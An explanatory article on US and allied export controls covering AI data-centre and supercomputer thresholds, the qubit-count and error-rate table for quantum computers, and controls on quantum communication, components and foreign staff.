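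The data-centre rule is stricter about American chips inside foreign products. Normally, a foreign-made product can fall outside US law if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Holland & Knight explains that companies cannot rely on this *de minimis* allowance if they have reason to know that the product will be put to a use restricted by section 744.24. The data-centre rule also applies when a data centre switches to a prohibited use after delivery, whereas if a Chinese cluster outgrows the supercomputer limit, a licence is required only for parts sent to it afterwards.

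### What falls between the rules

A cluster divided among several sites can fall outside the supercomputer definition whatever its total computing power. Suppose a Chinese company has four halls in different cities, each with 150 petaflops in single precision. Together they have 600, but BIS has said the definition concerns processors working in parallel at one location. The chip and data-centre rules still apply if the halls use American AI chips. If they use Chinese chips, an American company can generally supply ordinary servers and spare parts to all four without a licence, unless the buyer is on the Entity List or another control applies.

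This gap is more useful to AI developers than to weapons designers, because engineers can arrange some AI training so that distant sites exchange results only occasionally. Most large simulations need constant communication and would run very slowly if split across several cities.

The difficulty with the data-centre rule is deciding which sites count together. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sharing resources, balancing workloads "and" replicating data as a unified whole. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) uses "or" instead. Suppose two sites each provide 200 B300s (10.8 million TPP) to Chinese customers, and each keeps a backup of the other's data. On Katten's wording, the backups alone might link the sites and put both over the threshold. The phrase "as a unified whole" suggests that backups are not enough, but an operator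 would want BIS to confirm this.

Rented access to conventional supercomputers is a more serious gap. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces BIS's old advice on rented computing to an opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. It concludes that the November rule narrows this position but does not entirely overturn it. Section 744.24 counts TPP from advanced AI hardware, while the supercomputer rule depends on where the machine is. A Chinese institute could therefore rent time on a supercomputer outside China built from ordinary processors without triggering either rule, even to simulate weapons, which was one of the main reasons for the supercomputer rule. Controls on weapons work or on named organisations might still apply.

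Chips just below the limits of 3A090 leave a similar gap. A large enough Chinese cluster of them can be a supercomputer. But if a foreign company puts the same chips in a data centre outside the D:5 countries and rents it to a Chinese developer, neither the supercomputer control in section 744.23 nor section 744.24 applies.

### The 2023 executive order's limit

The United States had another definition of a large computing cluster in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It covered machines in one data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and capable of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Companies had to tell the government where any such cluster was and how powerful it was, but did not need permission to build it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

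The order counted integer or floating-point operations without fixing their precision. An H100 performs 1,979 teraflops at 8 bits, so reaching 10^20 operations per second (100 million teraflops) would take about 50,500 chips. Measured in TPP, that is 67 times the current data-centre threshold. The number of chips needed would have fallen quickly as low-precision arithmetic got faster. At 4 bits without sparsity, about 7,400 B300s or 2,900 Rubins would reach 10^20 operations per second.

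Those 2,900 Rubins would have 377 petaflops in single precision, less than twice the supercomputer limit. With H100s, the reporting limit was about 17 times the supercomputer limit by the same measure. The gap would have shrunk this much within a few years because the reporting limit let companies count operations on ever shorter numbers, while the supercomputer limit did not.

### Separate rules or one rule?

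One argument for merging the rules is that the same cluster can both run weapons simulations and train AI models. The official reasons for the two rules also overlap. In the November 2026 rule, BIS said that advanced AI models could help develop weapons of mass destruction, which was also a reason for the supercomputer rule, and called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

A single definition would also be easier for exporters to follow. In comments on the 2023 chip rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents American chipmakers, asked BIS to consider defining a data centre by its computing capacity and envelope, as it does a supercomputer. The association wanted to distinguish shared facilities that train AI models from smaller systems that only run them. It also warned that unclear rules lead companies with similar products to reach different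 conclusions about what they may sell.

However, a single threshold is hard to choose. If BIS replaced the supercomputer limits with 6.4 million TPP, the new limit would cover every machine that the present limits do, but also any group of 119 B300s, which fit in 15 servers. American companies would then need licences for ordinary processors and repairs at many small Chinese computing sites. If BIS used 12 million TPP instead, a machine with no faster low-precision hardware would not qualify until it reached 187.5 petaflops in double precision. Chinese centres could then build machines between 100 and 187.5 petaflops with parts that now need a licence.

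The rules also require suppliers to find out different things. A company selling processors to a Chinese centre needs to know what machine they will go into, while one selling AI chips to a data centre in Norway needs to know who the data centre's customers are. Merging the thresholds would not remove the need for either check.

Separate limits therefore seem justified, but there is less reason for separate ways of counting. BIS could use the same test in both rules to decide when servers or sites form one system, and it could say whether TF32 and emulated speeds count. This would close the gap for divided clusters in China without applying the supercomputer rule to every room with 15 AI servers. To cover conventional supercomputers that Chinese users rent abroad, BIS would also have to extend the data-centre rule to double-precision capacity, which AI chip specifications now describe poorly.

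## Why do the quantum-computer rules begin at 34 qubits?

No government has explained why the limit is 34 qubits instead of 30 or 40. BIS has said only that a near-term generation of quantum computers would have 34 good qubits and that this represents a high level of sophistication. One large server can simulate 34 qubits, which counts against the common guess that the limit marks the most that ordinary computers can simulate. The limit makes more sense as an early marker of engineering progress, set before there was much of a market to restrict.

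### The eight bands

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) created entry 4A906, which combines the number of physical qubits with the C-NOT error:

| Physical qubits | Highest C-NOT error at which the entry applies |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
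| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any |

The entry covers a machine if its error is at or below the threshold for its size. Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations* mistakenly describes the restricted machines as those above an error threshold.

Only qubits that are "fully controlled", "connected" and "working" count. A fully controlled qubit is one that the operator can calibrate, set to a starting value, use in operations and read out. A working qubit performs computations to the standard in the system's specifications. Qubits are connected if the machine can perform a two-qubit operation between any pair of them, though according to a note this need not mean "all-to-all connectivity". Presumably it is enough for the machine to link two distant qubits through others.

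These conditions exclude some very large devices. In 2025, physicists at Caltech reported trapping 6,100 atoms as qubits, three times the highest number in the table. They had not yet linked the atoms with two-qubit operations, so the array had no connected qubits and fell outside the entry.

The C-NOT error is the average for neighbouring physical qubits. Most machines do not perform a C-NOT directly but build it from another two-qubit operation and a few single-qubit ones. Manufacturers usually publish the error of the two-qubit operation they use, which is slightly lower than the true C-NOT error. Some companies also publish a median, which can be little affected by a few very bad pairs that would raise the average. An exporter with a machine near the edge of a band would need to make its own measurements.

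### Why larger machines may have more errors

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, larger machines can tolerate higher error rates and still correct their errors. They do so by detecting and undoing faults in the physical qubits that make up a logical one. In the surface code, the best-studied method, a patch of size d uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits. A common rule of thumb for its remaining error per round of correction is:

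logical error ≈ 0.1 × (physical error ÷ 1%)^((d + 1) ÷ 2)

If the physical error is above about 1%, adding qubits makes things worse. Below that, a larger patch can make up for poorer qubits:

- 97 qubits (d = 7) with an error of 0.1%: 0.1 × 0.1⁴, or 1 in 100,000
- 97 qubits with an error of 0.5%: 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or 1 in 160
- 1,457 qubits (d = 27) with an error of 0.5%: 0.1 × 0.5¹⁴, or about 1 in 160,000

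About 1,500 mediocre qubits can protect one logical qubit as well as about 100 good ones. The bands from 100 qubits upwards roughly follow this trade-off between number and quality.

Without error correction, machines in the upper bands would be almost useless. If a machine with 1,100 qubits and an error of 0.6% pairs up all its qubits and performs 550 C-NOTs at once, it has about a 4% chance of completing that step without a fault. A machine that only just meets the conditions of the first band performs 17 C-NOTs per step and could run nearly 600 steps before its chance of a faultless run fell to 37%. The first band therefore covers machines that could do useful work without error correction.

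*ArsoNISQ* (2023), a study of how much error different quantum programs can tolerate, gives some support for the 0.01% limit. It found that as the number of operations grows, the tolerable error falls roughly in proportion, and it extrapolated this to 56-qubit programs, which are generally too large to simulate accurately. At that size, three standard types of program, including Grover's search algorithm, could tolerate an error of about 0.01%, while a chemistry program needed 0.0001%. An error of 0.01% is therefore about where some programs of this size could run without error correction, although there is no sign that the negotiators used this reasoning.

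The top band does not fit BIS's explanation. BIS wrote that the tolerable error levels off at about 1% around 2,000 qubits, but the entry has no error limit for machines with 2,000 or more qubits. It would therefore cover a 2,000-qubit machine with a 3% error, which could not correct its errors with the surface code.

### The same numbers in many countries

Spain published the table in May 2023, and about ten other governments, including those of France, Britain and Canada, had adopted nearly identical tables by October 2024. PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export* reports the replies *New Scientist* received when it asked for the reasons. The British government refused to explain, citing security. The French embassy said the controls came from several years of negotiations under the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose discussions are confidential.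 An adviser to the EU suggested codebreaking and military strategy as possible reasons, but these apply to quantum computing in general and do not explain the number 34.

Nguyen (2025), in *Export Controls as Innovation Marketing?*, found no technical explanation for the limits in the European rules. The Dutch minister responsible wrote only that quantum computers contribute to certain advanced military applications. Scientists called the limits baffling or pointless. The American rule of September 2024 gave the fullest account, but Nguyen points out that it cites no studies and names no experts officials consulted.

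The 34-qubit threshold may reflect the machines that existed several years before the rule appeared. Lawfare reports that a proposed US entry for quantum computers dates from 2021, and that trouble coordinating between agencies and worries that acting alone would harm American companies reportedly delayed it.

The British text, in *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, has the same eight bands and definitions. But the American entry "applies to" two types of quantum computer, while the British one "includes" them, so the British wording leaves more room to argue that it covers other types.

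### Is 34 the limit of classical simulation?

To simulate a quantum computer in full, an ordinary computer stores one number, called an amplitude, for every combination of values the qubits could have. With 34 qubits there are 2³⁴ combinations, or about 17 billion. Each amplitude is a complex number and takes up 16 bytes at double precision:

17,179,869,184 × 16 bytes = 274,877,906,944 bytes, or about 275 gigabytes

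A large server has more memory than that, and so do four H100s between them. Each extra qubit doubles the requirement:

| Qubits | Memory for the full state | What can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17 gigabytes | A good graphics card |
| 34 | 275 gigabytes | One large server |
| 40 | 17.6 terabytes | A small cluster |
| 50 | 18 petabytes | More than even leading supercomputers usually have |

Published estimates agree with these figures. *Quantum-Inspired Machine Learning* (2023) puts the limit for a PC with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory at about 30 qubits. *Quantum Computing for Query Containment of Conjunctive Queries* (2026) gives about 16 terabytes for 40 qubits, which is the table's figure in binary units. *ArsoNISQ* puts the general limit of accurate simulation at around 55 qubits.

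Simulators can often handle more qubits than these memory figures suggest. If most of the amplitudes are zero, or the qubits are only weakly entangled (their states depend little on one another), the software can store the state in much less memory. Compression also helps. The table therefore shows the memory needed in the worst case, and even then, simulating 34 qubits is well within reach.

The calculation shows that simulation does not become impossible at 34 qubits, but not why the negotiators chose that number. They may have wanted a margin below the real limit, or had a cheaper computer in mind. Or they may have looked at what companies were about to sell, as American officials did with ordinary computers in the 1990s. IonQ, an American manufacturer, announced a 32-qubit machine in 2020, and another manufacturer, Quantinuum, launched one in 2023. A limit of 34 is just above both, but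 this explanation is a guess, and neither machine came close to an error of 0.01%.

The calculation shows that a buyer would gain little computing power from a 34-qubit machine, because a server could do the same work. The danger would have to come from what the buyer's engineers could learn by studying and operating the quantum computer. This fits the reasoning of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which describes the qubit count as a measure of advances in component design and system integration that make much larger machines possible.

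### Which machines reach the limits?

Manufacturers published the figures below between 2023 and late 2025. IonQ and Quantinuum use trapped ions as qubits, Google and IBM use superconducting circuits, and Atom Computing uses neutral atoms held by laser light.

| Machine | Qubits | Published two-qubit error | Limit for that size | Covered on these figures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IonQ Forte | 36 | About 0.4% | 0.01% | No |
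| Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 0.079% | 0.01% | No |
| Google Willow | 105 | 0.14% or 0.33%, depending on the operation | 0.1% | No |
| IBM Heron, third revision | 156 | Below 0.1% for 57 of 176 neighbouring pairs | 0.1% | Probably not |
| Atom Computing's 2024 machine | 256 | About 0.4% | 0.2% | No |
| IBM Condor | 1,121 | No detailed figure | 0.6% | Unclear |

Quantinuum's Helios, launched in November 2025, has 98 qubits, two short of the second band. A 100-qubit version with the same error rate would need a licence for most destinations, but at 98 qubits the machine would fall under the entry only if its error rate were about eight times lower. Quantinuum may not have chosen 98 to stay below the threshold, since it had earlier planned for 96. Its next machine, Sol, is due in 2027 with 192 qubits and would fall under the entry even if it were no more accurate than Helios.

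Willow is also close to being covered. It has enough qubits for the second band, but even its better error figure is 40% above the limit. Some of Heron's qubit pairs meet the 0.1% limit, but they are fewer than a third of the total, so its average is probably too high. A modest improvement in manufacturing could bring either design under the controls without adding qubits.

Atom Computing and Microsoft are building a successor to the neutral-atom machine, called Magne, in Denmark. It will have about 1,200 atoms. If its error is the same 0.4%, the increase in size alone will bring it under the controls, because the limit at that size is 0.6%. Denmark has adopted the same table, so the American exception for countries with equivalent controls may apply.

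The first band was probably empty in 2025, because no machine of that size had a published error rate near 0.01%. In October 2025, though, IonQ reported an error rate just below 0.01% in a laboratory test on two ions. If IonQ achieves that in a machine with at least 34 qubits, exporting the machine will require a licence.

Nguyen reasonably asks why governments restrict machines in the top band, with 2,000 qubits, when nobody can build one. However, machines in the second band were nearly on sale by the time Nguyen's article appeared.

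### What the table leaves out

The most important omission from 4A906 is the logical qubit. The entry's definitions count only qubits without error correction, and the C-NOT error is also measured on physical qubits. Quantinuum reported making 48 error-corrected logical qubits from the 98 physical qubits of Helios, or about two physical qubits for each logical one, whereas Nguyen gives the usual ratio as between 30 and 10,000. The entry doesn't cover Helios, though it would cover a machine with 2,000 poor qubits and no logical ones.

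Counting logical qubits would not be simple either. The ones on Helios are weakly protected, because two physical qubits per logical qubit leave little room to correct errors. Breaking a common form of encryption would take about 1,400 logical qubits that stay reliable through billions of operations, so a machine with 48 short-lived ones is less than a thirtieth of the way there. A limit on logical qubits would also have to specify an error rate, and a machine's figures would depend on which error-correcting code the operator was running. An exporter can establish the number of physical qubits before shipping, just as it can establish a chip's peak speed.

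Connectivity matters a great deal to users but hardly at all to the table. Suppose a machine has 100 qubits in a 10 × 10 grid, each able to interact only with its neighbours, with a C-NOT error of 0.1%. To perform a C-NOT between opposite corners, the machine first has to move one qubit's state across the grid:

- steps between the corners: 18
- exchanges needed to make the two qubits neighbours: 17
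- C-NOTs for those exchanges, at three each: 51
- total with the final operation: 52 C-NOTs, with about a 5% chance of a fault

Helios physically moves its ions, so it can bring any two together, and it performs the same operation with an error of about 0.08%. In the table, the grid machine counts as more advanced than Helios because it has 100 qubits. The measure also doesn't account for differences between grids. IBM's Nighthawk, from November 2025, has 120 qubits with 218 links between neighbours, compared with Heron's 156 qubits and 176 links. Nighthawk can run more complex programs, but both chips are in the second band.

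The rules do not take speed into account. Superconducting processors perform a two-qubit operation in well under a microsecond. Machines that move ions or atoms are often a thousand times slower, so a calculation that takes a superconducting machine a day could take one of them several years.

The entry explicitly excludes annealers, which settle gradually into a state that represents a good answer to an optimisation problem rather than running a program as a series of separate operations. One annealer, D-Wave's Advantage2, has over 4,400 qubits but no C-NOT error to measure. The exclusion is reasonable if the concern is codebreaking, because the best-known quantum method for breaking encryption needs a machine that can run long sequences of precise operations.

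Linked processors are harder to classify. Take two 60-qubit chips with an error of 0.08%. Neither is covered, because the limit at that size is 0.01%. If a link lets qubits on one chip interact with those on the other, the combined machine has 120 connected qubits and a limit of 0.1%. Suppose each chip has 100 neighbouring pairs and operations across the link have an error of 3%:

- one linked pair: (200 × 0.08% + 1 × 3%) ÷ 201 = 0.09%, so the machine is covered
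- ten linked pairs: (200 × 0.08% + 10 × 3%) ÷ 210 = 0.22%, so it is not

The machine with ten links is more useful but is not covered by the entry. This assumes that pairs joined by a link count as neighbours, which is unclear from the definitions. Selling the chips separately might still require a licence, because 4A906 also covers qubit chips and quantum links specially designed for a machine in the table.

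### How far are these machines from breaking codes?

Most public-key encryption relies on problems that a large quantum computer could solve with Shor's algorithm, which Peter Shor published in 1994. The usual benchmark is RSA-2048, a widely used system based on the difficulty of factoring a 2,048-bit number. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking it would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours, and Nguyen used this estimate in 2025. In May 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, revised the estimate to under a million qubits and less than a week.

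Two estimates from early 2026 were lower because they used more efficient error-correcting codes. Iceberg Quantum, an Australian start-up, estimated that fewer than 100,000 qubits could break RSA-2048. Madelyn Cain and colleagues calculated that 10,000 neutral atoms could run Shor's algorithm at a useful scale. They expected that 26,000 atoms could break P-256, a common elliptic-curve system, in a few days, and that RSA-2048 would take ten to a hundred times as long.

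| Estimate | Physical qubits | Multiple of the 2,000-qubit band |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 10,000 |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under 500 |
| Iceberg Quantum, 2026 | Under 100,000 | Under 50 |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 (P-256 in days) | 26,000 | 13 |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 (minimum) | 10,000 | 5 |

All of these estimates are for machines that nobody has built, and the lowest rely on error-correcting codes that engineers have tried only on a small scale. Still, the estimates fell by a factor of hundreds in seven years through better mathematics alone. A limit of 2,000 qubits looked arbitrary in 2019 because it was so far below the codebreaking range, but by 2026 it was a fairly cautious early warning.

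The codebreaking estimates do not explain the lower bands, because a machine with 34 or 100 qubits cannot threaten any encryption in use, whatever its error rate. However, Gidney's estimates assume an error rate of 0.1%, which is the limit in the second band. A company that can build 100 qubits of that quality has reached the accuracy that the designs in those estimates require, though it would still need thousands of times as many qubits.

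### The case for an early limit

The main argument for the table is that export limits do the least commercial harm when there is little to sell. When American officials raised the limits on ordinary computers in the 1990s, manufacturers already had customers waiting, and foreign competitors could take the orders. In 2024 hardly any quantum computer on the market met the conditions in the table, so few companies lost sales. Governments could also agree on the numbers before any of them had a large industry to protect. Officials argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) that acting together makes it significantly harder for adversaries to develop these technologies.

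The review policy also reduces the burden on sales to allies. Officials expect to approve applications for Country Group A:1, which consists mainly of Wassenaar members, and to refuse those for China and other countries of concern. Beck (2024) writes in *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing* that the presumption of approval also covers two more groups of partners, which include Israel and Singapore. But the rule itself mentions only A:1, so sales to those two countries would get case-by-case review. BIS expected about 800 extra submissions from the whole rule, which also covers chipmaking equipment and metal 3D printers.

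In late 2025 a buyer could still have ordered Helios, one of the most accurate quantum computers in the world, without the computer itself falling under 4A906. The classification of machines such as Helios does not support PC Gamer's prediction that foreign buyers would be able to get only "an extremely rubbish" quantum computer and that universities would probably have to abandon projects.

The controls may hinder research more than sales of complete machines. Nguyen argues that because useful quantum computers do not exist yet, the controls mainly restrict the knowledge and equipment of the laboratories trying to build them, which Nguyen calls "ringfencing". BIS partly accepted this point. It wrote that requiring licences for foreign staff from countries such as China would be "devastating" to progress, and gave them a general authorisation instead.

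European companies complain more about delays. The EU added quantum computers to its common list in 2025, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Export Controls*, reports that the industry group QuIC wants faster licensing and easier exports to South Korea, but that QuIC's paper has no data on how long licences take. Without that data, it is hard to judge whether the early limit has been as small a burden as its defenders suggest.

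The burden of these rules will probably grow. If Sol and Magne arrive with the expected numbers of qubits and no loss of accuracy, the table will begin to cover machines that manufacturers are trying to sell. Governments will then have to choose, as they did with ordinary computers, between raising the limits and requiring licences for a growing share of the market.

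## How are quantum communication, components and expertise restricted?

Hardly any quantum computers on sale in 2024 met the conditions in the qubit table, so at first the quantum rules mattered more for refrigerators, amplifiers, purified silicon and technical knowledge. Governments already controlled quantum communication equipment under a much older rule with no numerical threshold.

### Quantum key distribution

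Quantum key distribution (QKD) lets two people agree on a secret encryption key by sending single photons, or particles of light. The sender puts a random bit on each photon, choosing at random between two ways of encoding it, and the receiver chooses at random between two matching ways of measuring it. Afterwards they compare their choices over an ordinary channel and keep the bits for which the choices matched. An eavesdropper has to guess which measurement to make, and a wrong guess disturbs the photon. An eavesdropper who measures and replaces every photon will cause errors in about a quarter of the kept bits. If the two people check 20 of those bits, the chance of finding no error is about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). If they find too many errors, they throw the key away. Otherwise they use the unchecked bits to encrypt messages by conventional means.

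*The Quantum Revolution* (Freymann, Orbell and colleagues, 2026) describes quantum key distribution (QKD) as expensive, limited in range and still reliant on vulnerable conventional equipment. It describes post-quantum cryptography, new mathematical methods that run on ordinary computers, as the practical defence against future codebreaking. It nevertheless ranks China first in the world in deploying quantum communication.

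Exporters classify quantum key distribution (QKD) equipment under entry 5A002, which covers cryptographic equipment. Paragraph 5A002.c applies to anything "designed or modified to use or perform" quantum cryptography, which the regulations define as establishing a shared key by measuring the quantum-mechanical properties of a physical system. Wassenaar's members agreed on this control in the 2000s, so it is on the common list that all 42 have undertaken to apply. An American exporter needs a licence for every country except Canada, although a licence exception for encryption goods covers many sales.

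The control paragraph covers equipment based on its function, regardless of performance. It applies to two boxes that exchange a few key bits a second across a university campus as well as to the equipment for a national network. Exporters don't have to measure performance, and regulators never have to raise a limit as the hardware improves. But unlike the qubit table, the control can't exempt weak equipment.

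A similar control would not work for quantum computers because, unlike single-purpose QKD equipment, they run whatever program the owner chooses. A control on quantum computers "designed for codebreaking" would cover almost nothing, because no manufacturer would describe its machine that way. Extending the control to every machine that can run part of a codebreaking program would restrict even classroom models.

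### Chinese organisations on the Entity List

BIS has also restricted Chinese quantum organisations by name. In November 2021 it added the Hefei National Laboratory for Physical Sciences at the Microscale, along with the QKD manufacturer QuantumCTek and its Shanghai affiliate, to the Entity List. It said they had sought American goods for military purposes. It was worried about uses in detecting stealth aircraft and submarines, breaking encryption, and developing unbreakable encryption.

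On 9 May 2024, BIS added a much larger group of 37 Chinese organisations, 22 of them for quantum work, with a presumption of denial for licence applications (Huber, 2024, *Technology Controls to Contain China's Quantum Ambitions Are Here*). The 22 included the University of Science and Technology of China and the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences. BIS said that they had acquired or tried to acquire American goods to advance China's quantum technology, which has military applications. It gave a similar reason for adding seven more organisations in March 2025.

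The reasons given in 2021 covered sensing and communication as well as computing. The qubit table cannot cover quantum sensors, which might help to find submarines, because they do not have a C-NOT error. The Entity List avoids this problem because suppliers to a listed laboratory need a licence for anything subject to the EAR, even a refrigerator that is not powerful enough to fall under any control list entry.

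The list covers much less of the equipment made in other countries. A Finnish refrigerator with little American content may not be subject to the EAR, so the Beijing academy could buy one unless Finland restricted the export itself. For the same reason, the American controls on quantum components needed matching rules in Europe and Japan.

### Components and materials

The US rule of September 2024 and the EU list of November 2025 cover largely the same components, under different codes:

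| Item | Main limit | US entry | EU entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling systems | At least 600 microwatts of cooling power at or below 0.1 kelvin, for more than 48 hours | 3A904 | 3A504 |
| Low-temperature chips | Designed to work at 4.5 kelvin or below | 3A901.a | 3A501.a.15 |
| Signal amplifiers | Designed to work below 1 kelvin, at 2 to 15 gigahertz, with very little noise | 3A901.b | 3A501.b.13 |
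| Wafer probers | Designed to test chips at 4.5 kelvin or below | 3B904 | 3B504 |
| Purified silicon and germanium | Less than 0.08% of unwanted isotopes | 3C907 to 3C909 | 3C507 and 3C509 |

Superconducting quantum processors typically work at 0.02 kelvin or below, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. That is within 0.02 °C of absolute zero (−273.15 °C). A dilution refrigerator cools them to this temperature by circulating a mixture of two forms of helium. As atoms of the rare form, helium-3, move from a concentrated layer into a dilute one, they absorb heat from their surroundings.

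The rule's limit of 600 microwatts of cooling power at 0.1 kelvin is less power than a small indicator light uses. Cooling power falls roughly with the square of the temperature, so at 0.02 kelvin the same refrigerator can remove only about 600 × 0.2² = 24 microwatts. Every cable to the qubits brings in heat, so the cooling power limits how many qubits one refrigerator can hold. Some electronic copies of the rule give the limit as 600 milliwatts, far more than any commercial refrigerator provides, apparently because the conversion turned the Greek letter µ into an m.

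The entry also covers certain pulse tube coolers, which cool a refrigerator to about 4 kelvin before the helium mixture cools it further. A buyer therefore can't avoid the control by importing these coolers separately and assembling a refrigerator in their own country.

BIS set the limit by looking at the refrigerators then on sale. It reasoned that laboratories tend to use the weakest ones for basic research and that developers of large quantum computers use the strongest, but admitted that the distinction "is not clear-cut". Bluefors, a Finnish company, names some of its models roughly after their cooling power in microwatts, and its LD400 is below the limit while its XLD1000 is above it. A limit based on current products will become outdated, as the computer limits of the 1990s did. Because the entry refers to a system's rated power, a manufacturer could also design a model just below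 the limit, as Nvidia did with its H20 chip under the chip limits.

The export controls on chips and amplifiers apply to parts that help connect many qubits to ordinary electronics. Conventional control chips are generally rated only down to about −40 °C, so engineers keep them outside the refrigerator and run cables to the qubits. With thousands of qubits, the cables take up too much room and add delays. Companies are therefore developing chips that work inside the refrigerator at around 4 kelvin. Qubits also need special amplifiers because their signals are so weak that the noise of a normal amplifier would drown them out.

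A wafer prober tests chips while they are still on the silicon disc they are made on. Testing at low temperature has traditionally been slow, but the export-controlled probers let developers collect data from many qubit chips quickly. The control therefore restricts the pace of development more than the size of any one computer.

Some companies make qubits from single electrons in silicon. About one atom in 21 of natural silicon is silicon-29, whose nucleus acts as a tiny magnet and disturbs the qubit. The controls apply to silicon in which fewer than about one atom in 1,250 is silicon-29. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that suppliers normally ship this silicon with a certificate of its isotopes, which makes it easy to check against the limit. Few exporters could document a quantum computer's C-NOT error as simply.

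All of these components have uses outside quantum computing. Physicists, for example, use very low-noise amplifiers to search for dark matter. In 2024, BIS asked companies which of the items they used for other work, which suggests it did not know how much unrelated research the controls would affect.

### Why a few suppliers are easier to control

Dilution refrigerators are relatively easy to control, judged by the factors that Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart applied to ordinary computers in 1995. They are large and expensive, manufacturers sell few of them, and specialists usually install them. A government that wants to track them has to deal with only a handful of companies.

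The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* summarises a 2026 analysis by Dongyoun Cho and Maria Shagina of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a security research institute in London. They argue that controls work best at "choke points", where a few firms in allied countries make something that quantum computers cannot do without. Their clearest example is refrigerators, which only a handful of manufacturers make on an industrial scale, led by Bluefors and the British company Oxford Instruments. Enriched silicon and some control electronics also come from few suppliers. Lasers, optical parts and other control electronics have many more suppliers, so Cho and Shagina expect controls on those goods to raise costs and cause delays, but not to stop a determined buyer from getting them.

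Component controls are much stricter for some types of quantum computer than for others. Superconducting machines need dilution refrigerators, while trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines depend mainly on lasers and vacuum equipment. Trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines reached some of the highest qubit counts and lowest error rates in 2025. A buyer who cannot get a refrigerator may work on another type instead.

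Controlling a choke point also helps only if every country with a supplier does it. Britain refused Oxford Instruments a licence to export equipment to the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences. The academy then reportedly bought dilution refrigerators from the Finnish company Bluefors before Finland had fully introduced its controls. Oxford Instruments lost a sale, and the refusal barely inconvenienced the academy. Cho and Shagina think the EU's common list has made this kind of gap less likely.

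Materials are harder to restrict. Russia and China have some of the world's capacity to produce silicon-28, the isotope that silicon qubits need. Helium-3 and quantum-grade diamond fall mainly under older controls, whose coverage The Quantum Insider describes as uneven. China has its own restrictions on quantum encryption and on technology for cooling below 6 kelvin, so Western companies may also have trouble getting Chinese products.

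Cho and Shagina call the Western approach "anticipatory containment", because governments acted before a large commercial market existed. They warn that controls can eventually weaken a choke point. A supplier that loses Chinese customers has less money to develop its next product, and those customers have a reason to make their own, as Chinese refrigerator companies have already begun to do. They therefore want governments to invest in important suppliers as well as restrict their exports. In May 2026 the US government proposed to buy minority stakes worth $2 billion in nine quantum companies. Much of that money is for making quantum chips in the United States, whereas the leading refrigerator manufacturers are European.

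### Technical knowledge and foreign employees

A company can export controlled knowledge by email or in a conversation. Entry 3E901 covers technology for developing or producing the components in the table above, and 4E906 covers technology for quantum computers. The software controls on components are narrower, since entry 3D901 covers software for the amplifiers and wafer probers but not for the cooling systems or low-temperature chips. Published research is outside the EAR, as is most basic research that scientists intend to publish. A physicist can therefore describe a new amplifier at a conference in Shanghai but may need a licence to send a Chinese colleague their employer's unpublished drawings.

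The EAR also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in an American laboratory. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Under the normal rules, a company would need a licence before a Chinese engineer could work on a controlled quantum computer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided against requiring employers to get individual licences before sharing controlled quantum technology with foreign employees. More than half of the quantum-related degrees that American universities award go to temporary residents, and companies were already short of experts. BIS waived the requirement for citizens of most countries. For citizens of countries in Groups D:1 and D:5, which include China and Russia, it issued a general licence that lets employers share the technology but requires them to report it.

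Employers send BIS an annual report with roughly the information a licence application would contain. They must also tell BIS within 30 days when such an employee leaves. If BIS sees a national security risk in a particular case, it can require a licence for that person's continued access. Only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts, so a Chinese-born engineer who has become a Canadian citizen does not appear in the reports.

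The same rule was stricter for an advanced type of transistor used in new computer chips. The general licence for this transistor technology covers employees from D:1 and D:5 countries only if they already had their jobs on 6 September 2024. Companies need individual licences for later hires from those countries. BIS treated quantum research differently because it depends more on foreign experts and on exchanges between universities and companies.

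Reporting lets officials see who has learned what, but it prevents very little. An engineer could work on a controlled amplifier for most of a year before BIS received the annual report, and the notice of departure arrives after the person has gone. Still, barring these people from working in American laboratories could send their skills to a competitor sooner. The general licence covers sharing technology with the employee, but not sending it to the employee's former university in China.

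The general licence may not last. In 2024, BIS asked for comments on what would happen if it removed the licence, including how many staff would then need licences and whether companies would move research abroad.

### How the controls spread without Wassenaar

SIPRI reports that Wassenaar's members discussed controls on quantum computing but did not reach consensus. Russia had obstructed updates to the common lists after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so governments adopted the controls nationally.

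The United States gave other governments a practical reason to adopt equivalent controls by creating a licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls (IEC), for countries that have them. The exception applies item by item. If a country controls quantum computers but not cooling systems, an American company can use the exception to send it a controlled quantum computer but not a controlled cooling system. Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom are among the countries that qualify, according to The Quantum Insider.

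US export law still requires the government to try to add these controls to the multilateral list. For now, BIS distinguishes them with codes that have a 9 in the third position, such as 3A904 and 4A906. Some of the controls remain in older entries, so the code does not identify all of them.

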